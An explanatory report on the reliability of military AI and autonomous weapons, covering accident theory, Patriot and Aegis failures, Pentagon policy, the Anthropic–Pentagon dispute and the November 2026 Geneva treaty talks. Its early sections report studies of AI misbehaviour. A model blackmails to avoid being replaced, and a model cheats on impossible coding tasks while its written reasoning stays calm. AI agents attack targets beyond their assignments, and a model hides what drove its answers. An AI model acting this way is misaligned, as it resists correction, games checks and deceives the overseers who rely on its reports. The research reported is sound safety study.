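Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic also studied whether a model contains anything like emotions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, and recorded the activity inside the model as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the recordings and subtracted what all the emotions had in common to get a pattern of activity for that emotion.

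These patterns also appeared outside the stories and varied with the meaning of a message. For example, they changed with the dose of painkiller a user claimed to have taken, even when the rest of the message stayed almost the same.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened a pattern while the model was working, a technique called *steering*. They used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sometimes resorted to blackmail in a story where another AI system was about to replace it.

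| Change to the model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Strengthen "desperate" | 72% |
| Weaken "calm" | 66% |
| Weaken "desperate" or strengthen "calm" | 0% |

Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns "functional emotions" because they affect the model's behaviour in ways that resemble how emotions affect people. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything. The model probably learned these patterns from human writing, since predicting what a desperate character will do next requires some representation of desperation.

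These results are a problem for the argument that machines have no emotions to cloud their judgement. Arkin made that argument about robots with programmed rules, and it may still be true of them. But a language model can apparently pick up some of the effects of panic from its training text, even if it has no feelings. The results also give some support to critics who say that emotion restrains people. When the researchers weakened the pattern for nervousness, the model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations.

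Strengthening "calm" also made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong, so making a model as calm as possible would not be a complete solution either. A model like that, used as a military adviser, might tell a commander what he wanted to hear.

The emotional patterns don't always show in what the model writes. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 70 percent of the time when researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and about 5 percent of the time when they suppressed it. In one example, its written reasoning stayed composed while it cheated, so a supervisor who read only the text could have missed the warning.

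These results all come from one model in a few artificial situations, and the researchers altered its internal activity. The study doesn't show that the pressure of battle would affect a model the same way.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

AI agents that are not weapons have carried out attacks during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model.

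### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic itself says that models like these should not control weapons without human oversight. In July 2025 it was one of four American companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the military used Claude for intelligence analysis and planning. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes how negotiations over the military's use of Claude broke down in February 2026. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It did not think current models were "reliable enough" for such weapons and believed that using them this way would endanger both troops and civilians.

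The experiments support this claim only indirectly. They tested models on diplomacy, maths problems and office emails, not on telling soldiers from farmers. But a model that gives different answers to the same question, or resists shutdown unless the instructions are worded carefully, has not shown the consistency that a weapon would need. Anthropic also lost government business over its position, which makes the claim somewhat more credible, although the dispute led to a surge in public use of Claude.

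The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The military nevertheless used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts reached opposite results. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, saying the Pentagon had "ample support" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk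 label on Anthropic*).

The appeals court considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, though it did not find that Anthropic had meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted two pieces of evidence: Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court gave weight to Anthropic's ability to influence Claude through training and updates, although the company had since resolved the refusals.

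Anthropic worried that a model would attack when it should not, and the Pentagon worried that one would refuse when it should help. Both are failures of reliability, and a model could have both. The judges had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully, not whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

Anthropic asked the appeals court in October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The challenge was still pending in mid-November.

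On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. In the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two exceptions Anthropic described in February. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities". By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems.

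## Why do these failures recur, and what prevents them?

The machines in these cases range from a radar battery designed in the 1970s to a chatbot, but investigators keep finding the same weaknesses around them. Each weakness has a standard remedy, though there is little evidence for some of the remedies.

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, tightly linked systems have accidents nobody foresaw | Limit the area, the time and the number of shots | Mostly reasoning, plus experience in stock markets |
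| Contractors write software without hearing from operators | Involve operators from the start | Case studies, only one of them a success |
| War differs from the tests | Retest after changes and restrict use to tested conditions | Sound statistics, but hard to apply to weapons that learn |
| Crews lose skill | Train them on failures as well as routines | Small experiments and mixed results in Patriot units |
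| Reviewers misjudge the machine | Show its reasons and its uncertainty | Experiments with conflicting results |

### Accidents nobody foresaw

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however carefully people run them. Such systems are *complex*, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not expect. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. An organisation struggles to provide both the strict central control that tight coupling requires and the people on the spot who can improvise when complexity causes surprises.

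In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the example of a false alarm in 1979. American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack because data from a training tape entered the system during a momentary circuit failure at a ground station. Few testers would have thought to try that combination.

Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied Perrow's theory to them in *Army of None* (2018). If nobody can rule out accidents, an army also has to ask how much damage a weapon could do before a person regains control. Weapons that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a tired soldier who misidentifies a target may do it only once, and the soldier beside him may notice.

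Suppose a faulty update makes 20 armed drones mistake tractors for rocket launchers. Each drone attacks once an hour, and the operators take three hours to notice the problem and stop the drones. By then, the drones have destroyed 60 tractors. If each drone had needed new permission after its first attack, the total would have been 20. If the commander had also sent only five drones at first, it would have been five. Limiting the area where the drones can attack can help even if nobody knows what the fault is, as long as the area contains few civilians.

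Stock exchanges have tried something similar. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped wipe almost a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes, though most of it soon returned. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Scharre draws the comparison with war but notes its limit, which is that no outside authority can pause a war while both sides check their software.

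Limits on the number of shots can also weaken a defence. A missile-defence battery that must stop after ten interceptors will let some missiles through if 20 arrive together. Such limits therefore suit weapons that search for targets better than weapons that protect people from an attack already under way. No army has published a comparison of accidents with and without these limits, so the argument for them is mainly arithmetical.

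Perrow's theory can also make an avoidable accident look inevitable. The Patriot system at Dhahran was complex and tightly coupled, but as Ding points out, specialists already understood the clock error and had written a correction. He thinks the main problem was that the programmers did not know how soldiers used the software.

### Software built without its users

The usual rival to Perrow's theory comes from researchers who study *high reliability organisations*, such as the crews of American aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. These crews run dangerous technology with few accidents. The researchers credit experienced operators, a habit of learning from small failures, and a willingness to let the person who knows most take charge, so they see better organisation as the way to prevent accidents.

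Ding thinks both theories start too late, because they concentrate on what happens after a military receives its equipment. The Pentagon has traditionally bought software through a *waterfall* process. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design would cost too much. Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways: the displays confuse people under stress, nobody discovers how crews will really use the system, and faults that testers find go unfixed.

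An early Patriot control panel is an example of the last problem. Hawley, the Army psychologist, found in user tests that it was extremely easy to set off by accident. "An insect could land on it even and change the settings," he recalled. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the panel anyway.

To test his theory, Ding chose accidents that other scholars usually attribute to complexity or poor training. He looked for hazards that somebody had known about beforehand, that did not come from the system's complexity, and that more training could not have removed. He also checked whether early design decisions had made the system complex or left the crew unprepared.

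The USS Vincennes fits the theory well. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had used similar systems in the Vietnam War and argued for this until he was screaming at his boss, but he lost. The Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Auditors criticised the testing of Aegis in a report published three weeks after the shootdown. They had done the interviews before it, so hindsight did not shape their evidence. The Navy's 153-page investigation mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

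The third accident Ding discusses involved a ship's navigation system rather than a weapon. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched the system to a backup mode that let crew members at different stations take over the steering, and they lost track of who controlled which propeller. The system used touch screens instead of levers, and its designers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment. When the Navy surveyed its crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

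The crew was also exhausted and poorly trained, as the high-reliability school would predict. But that school praises experienced people who bypass awkward procedures, and here the captain's workaround contributed to the accident. He had got used to the backup mode, which removed safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions.

Ding's example of success is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit. Kessel Run's programmers worked in short cycles and kept asking users what they needed. The evacuation eventually took 2,627 flights and carried more than 120,000 people, and the software began to fail under the load. The programmers fixed the problem within 12 hours with help from the people planning the flights.

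This is fairly good evidence that early contact with users prevents confusing displays and speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents in general. Kessel Run's success involved one planning tool over 17 days, all four cases are American, and Ding does not compare accident rates for software built in the two ways. He also accepts that Perrow's theory explains the false missile tracks of 2003 better than his own, because developers would have struggled to discover that interaction between radars.

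The Pentagon is now adopting part of this remedy. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to bring operators and robotics companies together and to base purchases on exercises and combat performance, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The order emphasizes "rapid testing and fielding", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Ding had warned that the Pentagon tends to promote this way of working for its efficiency, not its safety. Operators can tell a developer early that a drone is hard to control, but that helps only if the developer has time to change it before the next delivery.

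### When war differs from the test

A test supports conclusions about the software and conditions tested. Suppose a weapon completes 300 realistic trials without attacking a wrong target. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be only about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰), so the rate is probably lower. But if all the trials took place in a desert, they show little about how the weapon would perform in a snowy town.

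Even elaborate military trials can be unrealistic. According to the audit of Aegis, threats at the test ranges came from a predictable area, and crews could guess that an attack was coming when other aircraft left. Real enemies also adapt. The plastic sheets around the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia changed the conditions for the Russian drones, while the drones' software stayed the same.

A weapon that learns during use is harder to test, because its first update replaces the software that passed the 300 trials. If the weapon updated itself every week, its owners would need to run 300 new trials a week to keep the same confidence. An army can avoid this by switching off learning in the field, collecting the data, and installing an update only after testing it at base. But the weapon may then adapt more slowly than the enemy does.

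Pentagon policy requires new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates. How strictly officials apply such rules depends on what they count as a change. Under an October 2026 memorandum on defences against drones, the services are not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This avoids pointless reviews when nothing has changed. But officials who refuse a request to use such a system must explain why in writing, and they are told to treat delay as a risk, so they have reasons to decide that a change is not material.

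Retesting also needs staff. KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the congressional audit of military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and six had identified risks in using them in operations. The Pentagon office that promotes responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the office's vacant posts.

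### Crews who seldom take over

Automation removes the routine work that keeps operators in practice but still relies on them to handle emergencies. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An operator who takes over only when the machine fails needs more skill than one who does the job every day, but has less chance to acquire it.

Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues turned off the automation while 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls reasonably well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. A missile crew depends mostly on these mental skills.

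Practising with a machine that sometimes fails can help. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support plant with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might fail. They still did not check everything they should have.

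The Army's experience with the Patriot was similar. Its changes to software, displays and training after 2003 did not stop crews from shooting down simulated friendly aircraft in later tests. The Army Research Laboratory set out to study whether Patriot crews were alert enough. Ding reports that after reviewing 20 years of the system's development, the laboratory's researchers warned against blaming operators too much.

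The effect of training would be hard to isolate, because the Army changed several things at once and rarely fired Patriots at real targets. The best reason to expect more from training is that crews never received much of it.

### When the machine's reasons help

Reviewers cannot tell which of a machine's recommendations to trust if all of them look equally certain. The obvious remedy is to show how confident the machine is in each one. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this on 30 flight instructors, who used an imperfect decision aid to handle icing in a flight simulator. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence as it changed stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and they were quicker to reverse their response after bad advice.

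A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. A figure that was accurate in testing may become inaccurate in use, because software can still report high confidence when it classifies objects unlike anything in its training data.

Explanations have a less consistent record. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations led them to follow fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the answer easy to check.

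The difference suggests that an explanation in targeting software helps if it leads the reviewer to evidence he can check, such as the date of a satellite image and the original picture. At Minab, a display reading "military compound, last verified 2016" with a current photograph beside it would have given a reviewer something to question. A statement that the building "matches the profile of a naval headquarters" would only have sounded more convincing. The experiment with Israeli personnel does not settle the matter, because it measured how readily people approved strikes, not how well they spotted errors.

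Language models add another problem, because the reasons they write may not be the ones that produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and looked at cases in which a model had used them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. An officer could check every step of such an explanation and still miss what led the model to its answer.

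### Adding a person

After an accident, officials often promise to keep a human in the loop. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains why this is not enough by itself. The paper, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares cases in which the cause lay with the user, the design or the organisation.

Their example for the user is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but keeps a human in the loop by requiring the driver to stay ready to take over. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's president wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while dealing with emails and calls. The driver who died had been watching a film and had ignored several warnings to hold the wheel. American regulators later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable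 misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 and added more prominent alerts, but drivers could still ignore some of the safety features.

Kahn and her co-authors compare how Airbus and Boeing design their airliners. Airbus generally programs its aircraft to stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, while Boeing has traditionally left the pilot the final say. They conclude that each approach has its own risks and that the worst confusion comes when a manufacturer departs from its approach without telling users. The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest example. Its software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing had not told pilots that this software existed. Pilots on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, were unable to counteract it, and the crashes killed 346 people.

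Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot and Aegis, which do similar jobs. The Army encouraged Patriot crews to rely on the system, whereas the Navy expected Aegis crews to make more decisions. Both systems had fatal accidents with a person at the console. Kahn and colleagues recommend minimum standards for what users must understand, consistent design, and regular reviews of the rules for using a system. An organisation has to do this in addition to assigning someone to watch the screen.

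A person in the loop can even make it harder to learn from an accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while the people who had bought and designed its navigation system kept their jobs, by Ding's account.

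### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons includes most of these remedies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original 2012 version aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and it listed human error, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks among the causes.

The current directive requires realistic testing and training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent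 military need.

The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as its chief drafter, Michael Horowitz, told Breaking Defense. It also does not clearly define its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". This flexibility lets the same rule cover a missile-defence battery with seconds to fire and a drone with hours to search, but it also makes violations hard to prove.

A more serious gap for recent cases is that the directive covers weapons but not software that proposes targets, so a system like Maven does not have to pass its reviews. The missile that hit the school at Minab flew to coordinates people had approved, so the Pentagon could have followed the directive in full and still destroyed the school. The directive does cover autonomous weapons that use AI, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is too broad when it reports that the directive does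 not cover the use and testing of AI.

Other rules apply to such software, including the laws of war and the Pentagon's general guidance on AI, but some are weak or unfinished. The targeting manual of April 2026 calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them, NDTV reports. The manual also says future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September to rewrite the directive, but it had apparently not published a new version by the start of December. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules in June as part of the annual defence bill. The rules would cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would need ways to intervene, systems would have to keep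 records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

With a shared record of that kind, the Patriot units in Kuwait in 2003 could have known about the false missiles reportedly seen in Jordan. The committee also wants to measure whether AI erodes soldiers' skills. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, whose independent testing office faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

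Horowitz worries less about the rewrite than some senators do, because he expects the military to want weapons that work. That is a good reason to expect attention to reliability but a weaker one to expect attention to civilian harm, because a weapon can reliably hit what its software selects even when the target list is wrong.

### Geneva, November 2026

A government can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, which is one reason many states want a treaty. In November 2026 they tried to start negotiating one at a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

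Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year, and more than 100 states wanted binding rules. The UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November without agreement on that plan. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, also lists the United States and Israel as opponents.

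The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to draft an "instrument". The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A month before the conference, 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee. Supporters of a new law argue that existing rules require commanders to achieve certain results, such as sparing civilians, but do not specify how much they must know about what a weapon will hit. Governments can therefore all claim to obey the law while using very different weapons. A common limit would also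 reduce the pressure to drop safeguards because a rival has done so. Some American military leaders have said that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The United States has long argued that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and that a ban written now could rule out systems that might spare civilians. It has preferred voluntary commitments, including a 2023 declaration on military AI that more than 50 governments endorsed. Russia also argues that existing law is enough, and that states have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

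Verification is a harder problem than either of these objections. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for its operator's approval may look identical to one that does not, and its owner could change the software after the inspection. Supporters can answer that many laws of war have no inspectors. In 1995 the same convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely, and the ban has largely held. But armies lost less by giving up those lasers than they would by giving up drones that can fight through jamming.

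States that want a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as others did to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then agree on strong rules without Russia's consent, but those rules would not bind Russia. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty without the main military powers might still discourage companies and smaller armies from building the weapons, but it would not have stopped the drone that flew into Zaporizhzhia.
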